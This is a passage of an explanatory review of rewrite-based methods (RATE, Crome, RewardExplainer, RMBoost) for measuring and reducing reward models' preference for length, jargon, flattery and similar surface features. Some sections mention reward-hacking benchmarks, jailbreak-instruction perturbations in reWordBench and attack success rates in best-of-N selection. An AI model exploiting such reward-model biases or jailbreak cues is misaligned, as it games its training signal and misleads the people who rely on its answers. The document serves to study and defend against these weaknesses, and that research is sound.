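Reber and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that detects whether a film review is positive. Length should have little effect on its output. When they selected reviews so that the longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive, the apparent effect of length grew in the plain comparison of averages. RATE's estimate stayed stable and close to zero, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly.

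For several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias in reward models may come from how it is measured. One model had been designed to reduce length bias, but under RATE the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the model seemed to penalise complexity instead. RATE is inexpensive to run, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

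RATE gives a correct estimate on average under two assumptions. The off-target changes must not depend on whether the editor is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the attribute. In symbols, if $W$ is the attribute, $Z$ stands for everything the editor leaves alone and $\xi$ for what it may change by accident, the score must have the form

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(x, \xi)$$

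If $\xi$ has the same distribution in both rewrites, the second term has the same average in both, and that average cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

Corrected typos probably satisfy the first assumption fairly well, because GPT-4o fixes them in both directions, but other changes do not. If an editor adds warmth whenever it makes an answer more complete, and removes the warmth along with the extra information, RATE will count the effect of warmth as part of the effect of completeness. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model penalizes typos more severely in an otherwise excellent answer.

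The attribute also has to apply to the response. One original response in the study was a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. The question was neutral, but it was negative according to the researchers' labels. The editor rewrote it to be positive and then negative again. The second rewrite, a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square", added a complaint that wasn't in the original.

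Length is difficult for a similar reason. Reber and colleagues told the editor to make responses longer or shorter and change nothing else, but an editor can hardly lengthen the Suez Canal answer without adding either information or padding. RATE measures the effect of whatever the editor adds, so a positive result could mean that the reward model gives higher scores to length or to the new information. Someone has to read a sample of the rewrites to find out what changed.

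A developer could apply the same idea to preference data by pairing the first rewrite with the second instead of the original. Both responses would carry the editor's general habits, so a reward model could no longer use these to identify the preferred one. Reber and colleagues didn't train a reward model on such pairs. The method would require an extra rewrite for each pair, and the second rewrite could introduce errors. For example, once the editor has removed the duration from the Suez Canal answer, it has to get "about ten years" from its own knowledge or a source to put it back.

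## Rewrites designed to teach a reward model to ignore surface features

RATE measures how much a reward model favours a feature such as length, but does not change the model. Developers can also use edits as training data to weaken such a preference. One method adds the feature to responses that lost a comparison, so that the feature is no longer correlated with being preferred. Another, Crome, edits one quality at a time and adds tie pairs, in which both responses count as equally good.

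### Adding the feature to the rejected response

Suppose the preferred answer about the Suez Canal gives the correct year and the rejected one says 1879. An editor changes only the rejected answer and keeps the preference label the same. The edited answer reads: "What a perceptive question! The Suez Canal opened in November 1879, after about ten years of construction." If the reward model has learned to reward flattery, it will score this wrong answer too high, and training on the pair will make it give less weight to flattery and more to the year.

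The preference label comes from the original pair, so it doesn't depend on the edit making the response worse. The label stays correct unless the edit makes the rejected response better than the preferred one. This method needs shallow rewrites, which would do little to improve a response.

The right number of such pairs depends on how skewed the existing data is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. In 1,000 pairs of this kind, the response with the list would be preferred in 655 and rejected in 345. Adding 310 pairs with a list only in the rejected response would bring both counts to 655, so lists would no longer predict the label, while adding more than 310 would make lists predict rejection.

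### Retraining against five features

The study covers length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. To measure the biases, the researchers took 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each question twice, as in RATE, so that one version had more of the feature than the other. Three people and four reward models trained on the Skywork data compared each pair of versions.

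On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The exception was structure, where the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and people did so about as often.

The researchers suggest that reward models amplify slight skews in their training data. Jargon may be an example, since the response with jargon won 54.4% of the Skywork pairs in which only one response used it. But they didn't train models on data with different skews, so their evidence is only correlational.

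They then trained the same reward models further, on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. For each new pair, GPT-4o wrote the feature into the rejected response. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | How often the models preferred it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
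| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Training reduced the models' bias toward every feature and barely changed their RewardBench scores, but agreement with human judgments clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Three of the researchers supplied the human judgments on vagueness because the questions required expertise. Training on jargon, length and vagueness together also reduced all three biases, but lowered RewardBench accuracy by about 0.9%.

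Structure and sycophancy show the weakness of the method. The models already agreed fairly well with people about lists, and they preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did, but further training reduced both preferences anyway. This is expected, because the feature was on the rejected side in all 500 sycophancy pairs and in at least 750 of the 1,000 structure pairs, so it predicted rejection. A developer might welcome the drop for sycophancy, since people's liking for agreement is not obviously something to copy. It would be better to match the number of new pairs to the skew for lists.

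Edit traces may also explain part of the improvement. GPT-4o made both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions for adding a feature, so a reward model could have learned to recognise the way GPT-4o adds jargon. The second rewrite in the test controls for GPT-4o's general habits, but not for those specific to adding jargon.

### Finding the features by adding and removing them

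A developer has to name a feature before training against it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, have a language model propose the features, then check each one by editing. The procedure starts with two responses that a reward model has scored:

1. A second model, the explainer, names something that the higher-scoring response does and the other doesn't, such as using bullet points.
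2. An editor adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
3. The reward model scores both edited versions. The explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

He and colleagues used the results to train the explainer with DPO, preferring explanations that passed both checks to ones that didn't. For one reward model, FsfairX, the share of Qwen3-4B's explanations that passed both rose from 32.3% to 48.4%. The share for GPT-4o, without special training, was 35.6%. About a quarter would have passed if the scores had moved up or down at random. Just over half of the trained explainer's explanations still failed at least one check.

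The checks depend on good edits. Before editing, a language model therefore finds short quotations that show the behaviour in each response, and the program drops any behaviour that doesn't clearly separate the two. The editor then works around the quotations. Two AI judges rated the edits from 1 to 10 for making the requested change and little else:

| Method | Judge | Addition | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
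| Plain instruction | GPT-5 mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| With quotations | GPT-5 mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Plain instruction | GPT-4.1 mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| With quotations | GPT-4.1 mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Removing a behaviour was harder than adding one in every case, probably because a behaviour can run through a whole response, while one phrase may be enough to add it. The quotations helped most with removal. However, part of their advantage may come from dropping the unclear cases, and GPT-5 mini rated its own edits.

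Highly rated edits can still change things they weren't meant to. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the answer says both that cattle have wings and that they can't naturally fly. The editor had to make the answer more direct, so it added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the edit had also supplied a clear, correct answer, which the original lacked.

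To find harmful biases, He and colleagues looked at pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people, and kept only the explanations that passed both checks. For a reward model based on Mistral 7B, this produced six features:

- padding
- polished, formal wording
- repeating the user's own context
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

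RMBoost's definition of verbalized calibration includes stating confidence as a percentage, so an upgrade that adds an unchecked percentage would strengthen a bias this reward model already had.

GPT-4o then wrote each feature into the rejected responses of 500 Skywork pairs. A second call to GPT-4o checked that only the rejected response had the feature and that the preferred one was still better. For the Mistral model, 775 pairs passed this check and a length limit, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six features would yield. This suggests that most attempts may be unusable even when the edit only needs to be superficial.

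For training, He and colleagues mixed the new pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained a copy of each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether a reward model resists misleading cues, and JudgeBench tests general ability. The figures are percentages:

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
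|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
| Skywork V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |
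| | JudgeBench | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

The control, which used only ordinary pairs, produced about 60% to 71% of each improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork V2, the strongest model at the start, hardly changed.

The six features are mostly matters of style, yet in RewardHackBench's style category, models trained on the targeted pairs never did better than models trained on ordinary ones. Their advantage came mainly from the categories for broken reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers. The targeted pairs may have taught the models to give more weight to substance in general, without teaching them to ignore those six features.

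### Crome: editing one quality at a time

Crome names the qualities that should matter in an answer and doesn't name any surface features. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each question and list five such qualities. When a question asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

The model then edits existing responses, one quality at a time. It makes the preferred response in a pair worse and the rejected response better, changing as little else as possible. The program pairs each edited response with its original. For the global-warming question, the response edited to be more accurate explains how darker surfaces absorb more radiation, while the one edited to be more concise has shorter descriptions.

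Starting each upgrade from a rejected response reduces the risk of "improving" an answer that needs no improvement. Mixing upgrades with degradations also makes signs of editing less useful to the reward model for predicting which response is preferred. But an accuracy upgrade may still make a response longer by adding explanation.

### Tie pairs from unrelated questions

Crome addresses this problem with tie pairs, which it makes by taking two answers to one question and attaching them to a different question. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, are attached to a question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting devices. Neither answer is of any use there, so they count as a tie, and the reward model is wrong if it scores the longer one higher.

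Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores, and let σ be the function that turns a score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability. The loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is the average of the losses for the two possible labels. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 for a difference of 1 and to 1.55 for a difference of 3, whichever response scores higher. The full training loss adds these terms to the usual loss for the original pairs and the edited ones:

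$$L = \sum_{\text{preference pairs}} -\ln \sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie pairs}} L_{\text{tie}}$$

The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. (The formula that Srivastava and colleagues print has an extra minus sign in the tie term. Taken literally, it would push the scores of tied responses apart, so it is presumably a slip.)

Some of the tie pairs consist of an original answer and its edited version. These pairs also discourage the reward model from scoring text higher or lower just because it was edited.

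### Keeping the pairs that the baseline gets wrong

Crome generates about eleven new pairs for every original pair and keeps only about two and a half of them. To select them, Srivastava and colleagues first train a baseline reward model on the original data. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the second response being better, the program keeps a pair when

$$|p - t| > 0.2$$

where $t$ is 1 if the label favours the second response, 0 if it favours the first and 0.5 for a tie. The program drops an edited pair if the baseline is already more than 80% sure of the right label, because the model would learn little from it. It keeps a tie pair only if the baseline prefers one of the two responses with a probability above 70%.

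Crome's rule is nearly the opposite of RMBoost's filter, which drops a pair when an AI judge disagrees with the label. It concentrates training on useful pairs but also tends to keep failed edits. Suppose 10% of edits fail, and the baseline is confident in the label for 70% of the good pairs but only 10% of the failed ones. Out of every 100 pairs, the filter would keep 27 good ones and 9 failed ones, raising the share of failed edits from 10% to 25%. Srivastava and colleagues mention further quality checks, such as automatic scoring for fluency, but a fluent edit can still have the wrong label.

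### Results on RewardBench

The main experiments used about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary reward models, which score one response at a time, and pairwise models, which take two responses together and select one. They compared Crome with plain training and with RRM, an earlier method that recombines existing responses without rewriting them. In some RRM pairs, the preferred response answers the question and the rejected one answers a different question.

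For pairwise models based on Gemma 2 9B, these are the percentages of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three training runs:

| Section | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Chat Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| Average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |

Safety and reasoning account for more than 90% of Crome's lead over RRM. The averages varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points for Crome and 0.12 for RRM, so chance in training doesn't explain the gap. More data doesn't explain it either, because RRM's average stayed at about 82.6% when Srivastava and colleagues gave it 50% more examples to match the resources used for Crome's edits.

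Crome did less well on Chat Hard in other settings. Across three base models and both types of reward model, it scored below RRM in three of the six combinations, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, though it always beat plain training. RRM has an advantage on Chat Hard because it trains directly on answers to the wrong question, which are among the rejected responses in that benchmark section. Crome's ties compare irrelevant answers only with each other.

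Crome's lead was also smaller on RewardBench 2, where it scored 63.6%, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for plain training. It beat RRM by more than 9 points on both factuality and safety. But on precise instruction-following and mathematics, it scored about 2 points below even the plain model.

On new pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome ranked 74.0% correctly, compared with 74.6% for plain training and 75.2% for RRM. So the edits didn't help on the kind of data the model had started from. Distribution shift may have slightly lowered its accuracy, or UltraFeedback's labels may favor some surface features, so that a model that ignores those features loses a little accuracy.

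Crome's results depend on the quality of the editor. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B as editor, the average was 85.15%, which roughly halved its lead over RRM. But Crome seems to do more than pass on the editor's knowledge, because the trained models outperformed the editors, used as judges, by 2.9 and 2.2 points on average. This fits RMBoost's premise that models edit more reliably than they judge, although the trained models had also learned from the original UltraFeedback labels.

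### Surface changes and length

To test whether a reward model ignores surface features, which the RewardBench average doesn't show, Srivastava and colleagues used reWordBench. It changes RewardBench's prompts and responses in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. Its data was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description.

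The pairwise model trained with Crome ranked 72.7% of the altered pairs correctly, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for plain training. These figures are 15, 18 and 21 points lower, respectively, than on the unaltered pairs, so Crome reduced the model's sensitivity to such changes but came far from eliminating it.

Srivastava and colleagues also report results for each of 23 kinds of change. Crome beat RRM on 21 of them, with an average lead of 9.1 points. Three kinds that add jailbreak instructions (text meant to make a model drop its safeguards) to a harmful prompt contributed 5.6 of those points. The median lead, also 5.6 points, is a better guide to Crome's lead on ordinary changes such as typos.

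Crome's worst result was on a change to code responses that appends the incorrect program to the correct one, and vice versa, so that the added program never runs. It scored 31.1 points below RRM, probably because its degradations teach the model to penalise visible errors and the model fails to detect that the added code has no effect.

Length is the surface feature with the clearest test. Srivastava and colleagues selected the RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. A model that always preferred the longer response would get all of these pairs wrong. The reward model with plain training got 63.5% right, compared with 67.7% for the one trained with RRM and 83.2% for the one trained with Crome.

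Crome modestly improved best-of-N selection. When Gemma 2 9B wrote 32 responses to each harmful prompt in WildGuardTest, the attack succeeded in 39.4% of cases if Crome's reward model selected the response and 42.1% if the plain model did. With only two responses, the rates were 32.2% and 32.8%. Selecting from more responses therefore made the chosen answers less safe under both reward models, but attack success rose less with Crome.

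### What the ties add to the edits

Srivastava and colleagues also tried tie pairs that require rewriting. One kind pairs a response with its paraphrase. For another kind, which they call causally aligned, they raise the rejected response to the quality of the preferred one without changing its style, then treat the two as tied. Both kinds can produce false ties, because a paraphrase may change the meaning and an improved response may still be worse than the preferred one. Pairing two answers with an unrelated question avoids this risk because it leaves both answers unchanged.

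They write that every kind of tie pair beat single-quality edits alone. The gains printed on their RewardBench chart don't seem to support this. Read in the order of the chart's legend, these are the leads over RRM in percentage points:

| Training data added to the original pairs | Lead over RRM |
|---|---|
| Single-quality edits only | 3.5 |
| Edits and unrelated-question ties | 5.4 |
| Edits and paraphrase ties | 3.3 |
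| Edits and causally aligned ties | 3.4 |
| Edits and both unrelated-question and causally aligned ties | 4.6 |

On this reading, only the sets with unrelated-question ties did better than the edits alone, and the edits account for roughly two thirds of Crome's lead. The claim may hold for reWordBench, where causally aligned ties gave the best result, 12.5 points above RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the choice of qualities matters. They replaced the original qualities with five features that are often superficial: emojis, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. RewardBench accuracy fell substantially, so the improvement depends on what the edits change and can't come only from having more rewritten text in the training data.

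### A theorem about cleaner edits than the real ones

The 2025 preprint includes a theorem meant to explain why edits to quality should make a reward model ignore surface features. Every attribute in the theorem is either present (+1) or absent (−1), and there are $k$ qualities, $\ell$ surface features and $m$ edited pairs. The true score depends only on a few qualities and products of two qualities, while the learned score may also use surface features. Each edit reverses one quality and leaves every other attribute unchanged.

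If $\theta$ stands for the true weights and $\hat\theta$ for the learned ones, the theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert_2 \le 4\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{rest}} \rVert_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains all the true weights except the largest few. The number of surface features appears only inside a logarithm. Even thousands of them would therefore add little to the error if there were enough edited pairs.

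The theorem depends on the assumption that changing a quality never changes a surface feature. Elsewhere in the preprint, Srivastava and colleagues write that such edits can also change surface features, and they give this as a reason for using tie pairs. Their list for the global-warming question also contradicts the assumption, because making an answer more concise makes it shorter. The theorem therefore describes ideal edits, not the ones Gemini makes. It also covers only the edited pairs, so it doesn't explain what the ties contribute.

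The bound is also too loose to be useful at the scale of the experiments. The proof allows fewer than $k/80$ weights to count as "the largest few". With five qualities that means none, and the first term alone permits an error of about 4.5 times the sum of the sizes of all the true weights, which is more than the error from setting every learned weight to zero. The theorem therefore can't explain Crome's results, though this isn't evidence against Crome, since bounds of this kind are often loose. The version published at ICLR in 2026 leaves out the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

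A simpler calculation shows why the ties might help. Suppose the reward model's score depends on one quality, $C$, and on length, $S$:

$$r = \alpha C + \beta S$$

If an edit changes $C$ from −1 to +1 without changing the length, the score rises by $2\alpha$. The length weight β cancels out, so the pair does nothing to reduce an existing preference for length. If the edit also makes the response longer, the score rises by $2(\alpha + \beta)$, and the model can fit the label by increasing either weight. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, $C$ no longer differs between them, so their scores differ by $2\beta$ and the tie loss is lowest when β is zero.

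But a reward model can also take relevance into account. Let $\rho$ be 1 if an answer addresses the question and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that

$$r = \alpha C + (\beta_0 + \beta_1 \rho) S$$

In Crome's ties, $\rho$ is always 0, so they push $\beta_0$ towards zero but leave $\beta_1$ free. The model could therefore stop favouring length in irrelevant answers but still favour it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues similarly write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which is weaker than teaching it to ignore bullet points.

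Causally aligned ties keep the original question, so they do constrain $\beta_1$, provided that the editor makes the two answers equally good. This may be why they did best on reWordBench, where the answers remain relevant and only their surface changes. Edits that change length in opposite directions, such as improvements to completeness and to conciseness, should help for the same reason, and could explain some of Crome's success on pairs where the correct response is shorter.

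## Whether rewrite-based data improves reward models

Crome's gains on RewardBench came from edits and tie pairs together, so they only partly show the effect of rewrites alone. Shen and colleagues tested RMBoost's rewrites more directly. Whether rewrites count as an improvement depends on whether they are compared with no extra data, other synthetic data, or the original labels they might replace. It also depends on how closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

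Shen and colleagues trained four small reward models on each of their three datasets. Each model learned from the dataset's original preference pairs, from synthetic pairs alone, or from a mixture. PaLM 2-L wrote the synthetic responses. "Judged pairs" are ordinary responses with an AI judge's labels, and the figures are percentages of test pairs ranked correctly:

| Reward model | Dataset | Original pairs | Rewrites only | Original + rewrites | Original + RLCD pairs | Original + judged pairs |
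|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Nano-1 | QA Feedback | 63.67 | 61.33 | 67.97 | 64.06 | 61.33 |
| | Ultra Feedback | 79.69 | 74.61 | 90.23 | 88.67 | 76.17 |
| | TLDR | 74.61 | 71.48 | 77.34 | 76.56 | 73.83 |
| Gemini-Nano-2 | QA Feedback | 67.58 | 60.55 | 68.36 | 66.80 | 65.23 |
| | Ultra Feedback | 92.97 | 79.30 | 94.14 | 93.75 | 89.06 |
| | TLDR | 80.47 | 73.44 | 82.81 | 81.26 | 79.69 |
| PaLM 2-XXS | QA Feedback | 70.31 | 64.06 | 75.00 | 70.31 | 64.06 |
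| | Ultra Feedback | 90.63 | 78.13 | 93.75 | 93.75 | 89.56 |
| | TLDR | 71.48 | 66.80 | 72.66 | 72.27 | 70.31 |
| Gemma 2B | QA Feedback | 60.05 | 56.92 | 61.47 | 60.55 | 56.64 |
| | Ultra Feedback | 86.28 | 68.71 | 87.88 | 87.50 | 82.81 |
| | TLDR | 70.69 | 65.65 | 71.53 | 71.48 | 67.67 |

### Adding rewrites to the original pairs

Adding rewrites raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of reward model and dataset. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 10.5 points, with a median of 2.0.

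The largest gain, for Gemini-Nano-1 on Ultra Feedback, is probably atypical. Trained on the original pairs alone, this model had an accuracy of only 79.69%, while the other three reached between 86% and 93%. Adding RLCD or West-of-N pairs also raised its accuracy by about 9 points, so much of the gain may be due to its low starting accuracy.

The smaller gains may be due to chance. If each test used 256 pairs, as seems likely from the figures, a gain of 0.78 points comes from only two pairs. All twelve results were gains, which is unlikely to be luck alone, but they aren't independent because the four reward models used the same rewrites and test pairs.

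No experiment added an equal number of new human-labelled pairs, so the table doesn't show how rewrites compare with more of the original kind of data. Quantity alone doesn't explain the gains, though, since adding judged pairs lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations, by 0.8 to 6.3 points.

The ratio of synthetic to original pairs also matters. Shen and colleagues aimed for equal numbers, but automated filters reduced the synthetic share to between 30% and 50%. The AI judge removed a quarter of the rewrites, which alone would leave a share of 43%. A share of 30% means that the filters removed more than half of the synthetic pairs, presumably under other rules as well. In a pilot on QA Feedback, using seven synthetic pairs for every original pair made the reward model worse, though Shen and colleagues give no figures. At that ratio, 87.5% of the training examples are synthetic, so any distribution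 shift or systematic labelling error has much more influence.

The gains were smaller for a larger reward model, Mistral 7B. Rewrites raised its accuracy from 87.43% to 87.9% on Ultra Feedback and from 74.65% to 75.01% on TLDR. Shen and colleagues report that both gains are statistically significant. The full test sets contain 4,239 and 83,629 pairs, so the gains would amount to about 20 and 300 pairs. A gain of 20 pairs would be significant only if the models trained with and without rewrites ranked at most about 100 of the 4,239 pairs differently. The rewrites therefore seem to have changed very few of Mistral's rankings.

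The quality of the rewriting model affects the results too. When GPT-3.5 wrote the rewrites, Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy on QA Feedback fell from 63.67% to 63.28%, but with GPT-4 it rose to 66.02%. On TLDR, both models' rewrites raised accuracy from the 74.61% achieved with the original pairs, to 77.73% for GPT-3.5 and 78.52% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L from 2023. A current model would probably fail at fewer edits, but it would also make fewer errors as a judge, so it's unclear whether rewriting would keep its advantage.

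Shen and colleagues also tested a variant that degrades existing good answers instead of generated ones. For Gemini-Nano-1, this variant scored 68.75% on QA Feedback, 89.45% on Ultra Feedback and 79.30% on TLDR. It scored higher than ordinary RMBoost on QA Feedback and TLDR, and slightly lower on Ultra Feedback. These pairs contain only degradations, which increases the risk from edit traces. The results show no obvious harm, though, perhaps because the original pairs in the mixture are unedited.

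### Rewrites compared with other synthetic data

In the mixtures, RMBoost's rewrites beat RLCD pairs in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied in the other. The lead was usually small, with a median of 0.85 points, or about two test pairs out of 256. The two large leads, of 3.9 and 4.7 points, were both on QA Feedback.

The ranking of the methods was less consistent without the original pairs. RLCD did better in four combinations, including all three with Gemini-Nano-2, and tied in one. This version of RLCD differs from the one Yang and colleagues designed, which might have done better or worse.

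Rewritten pairs had a much clearer lead over judged pairs, at 2.4 to 14.1 points in the mixtures. One would expect this if PaLM 2-L edits more reliably than it judges. West-of-N pairs also did poorly, lowering accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations when added to the original data. Pace and colleagues had reported gains with their own version of West-of-N, so this comparison may not show the method at its best.

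To test whether the higher accuracy leads to better responses, Shen and colleagues used best-of-N selection. A language model wrote nine responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. An AI rater then compared the choices. RMBoost's reward model won 60.3% to 80.2% of the comparisons, depending on the dataset and the rival method.

These are large margins for models that often differ by about a point in accuracy. The rater was a Gemini Pro model that Shen and colleagues had trained on the original preference pairs, so it may share biases with the reward models. They also don't explain how they counted cases where both reward models picked the same response. More importantly, all the rivals were trained on other synthetic data. Without a reward model trained only on the original pairs, the test can't show that adding rewrites improved the selected responses.

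### Replacing the original labels

Reward models trained on rewrites alone did worse than those trained on the original pairs in all 12 combinations. The gap was 2.3 to 7.0 points on QA Feedback, 3.1 to 7.0 on TLDR and 5.1 to 17.6 on Ultra Feedback. The other synthetic methods also did worse than the original pairs every time.

Shen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the original data, because the test pairs come from the same source. It also used roughly equal amounts of original and rewritten data, although rewrites are easier to produce in bulk. In a pilot on QA Feedback with about three times as much synthetic as original data, they saw some improvement. They left this out of the main results because their hand-made filtering rules relied on a good deal of human judgment.

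They describe the original labels in all three datasets as human, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels by rating the 255,864 responses that Cui and colleagues had collected for 63,967 instructions. Cui and colleagues' table of preference datasets lists UltraFeedback's annotator as AI, and lists human annotators for QA Feedback and for the OpenAI summaries that TLDR uses.

The largest gaps in RMBoost's table therefore show that GPT-4's labels are better than PaLM 2-L's rewrites at predicting GPT-4's labels, not that human labels are better than rewrites. The test pairs are also relatively easy, because Shen and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.5.

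Accuracy of around 90% on these pairs is weak evidence of agreement with people. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback's aspect scores, it matched human preferences on four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average.

### A reward model for mathematics tutors

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* provides a better test of replacing human labels. Its original training data is 2,979 pairs of replies to pupils who have made a mistake. People rated the replies on eight aspects, and a weighted sum of the ratings determined which reply ranked higher.

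Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the upgrades and degradations, which covered aspects such as locating the mistake, guiding the pupil step by step and addressing the main misunderstanding. The researchers then tested reward models on 414 pairs. People had compared 337 of these directly, and the researchers inferred the rest: if A beat B and B beat C, A also counts as better than C. The table gives the percentage ranked correctly:

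| Training data | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Rewrites only | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Original pairs and all rewrites | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Original pairs and rewrites that better address the misunderstanding | 74 | 69 | 68 |
| Original pairs and rewrites that better locate the mistake | 74 | 70 | 70 |

Here, unlike in RMBoost, training on rewrites alone worked as well as training on the original data. But there were almost four times as many rewrites as original examples, and the program still needed the human ratings to decide which replies to improve and which to worsen.

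Adding all the rewrites to the original pairs made little difference. Adding only one kind of rewrite raised the smallest model's accuracy from 68% to 74%, or about 25 more pairs judged correctly, while adding other kinds lowered it to as little as 67%. The larger models gained at most one percentage point.

The researchers report that both gains to 74% are statistically significant, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.047. However, they found these combinations by trying different kinds of rewrite and comparing the results on the test set. If they tried all 15 kinds in the data, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.003, and neither gain would pass.

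Even so, the model that ranked 74% of the pairs correctly did better than much larger general-purpose reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, ranked 64% of the same pairs correctly. Aspect-guided rewriting may be most useful in a narrow field like this, where general reward models haven't learned what people value.

The study also supports the claim that editing produces more reliable labels than judging. When two people checked samples of the rewritten pairs, they agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models, used as judges, matched human choices on at most 66% of pairs. This comparison overstates the difference, because most of the judged pairs were close in quality, while the rewritten pairs were deliberately made to differ.

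### Prompts unlike the training set

RMBoost's main table can't show whether the gains extend to new kinds of prompts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *RM-Distiller* by testing the method on outside benchmarks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using 10,000 examples from the Skywork collection. One experiment used only the prompts, and GPT-4o supplied the labels or rewrites. The other started with the existing preference labels.

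Besides RewardBench, they used RM-Bench. *RightDiff* describes RM-Bench as a test of two weaknesses that RewardBench rarely exposes, which are missing subtle errors and favouring polished style. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

| Starting point | Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Ordinary pairs with GPT-4o's labels | 70.3 | 56 |
| | RMBoost | 67.3 | 53 |
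| | RM-Distiller | 79.5 | 61 |
| Existing labels | Original pairs | 73.8 | 63 |
| | RMBoost | 80.3 | 59 |
| | RM-Distiller | 83.6 | 66 |

With prompts only, RMBoost did worse than having GPT-4o judge ordinary pairs, which is the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found. GPT-4o is a better judge than PaLM 2-L, so avoiding its errors may simply have been worth less. When Qwen3-14B replaced GPT-4o in the same experiment, RMBoost did come out ahead on RewardBench, 75.2% to 71.8%. (Qwen's RM-Bench figures for RMBoost are identical in both experiments, which suggests a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

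With existing labels, RMBoost gained 6.5 points on RewardBench but lost about 4 on RM-Bench. The loss is surprising because RM-Bench uses inserted errors, much like those in a degradation. The rewrites may have strengthened a preference for some surface feature, though Zhou and colleagues don't test this. They also implemented RMBoost themselves, to compare it with their own method.

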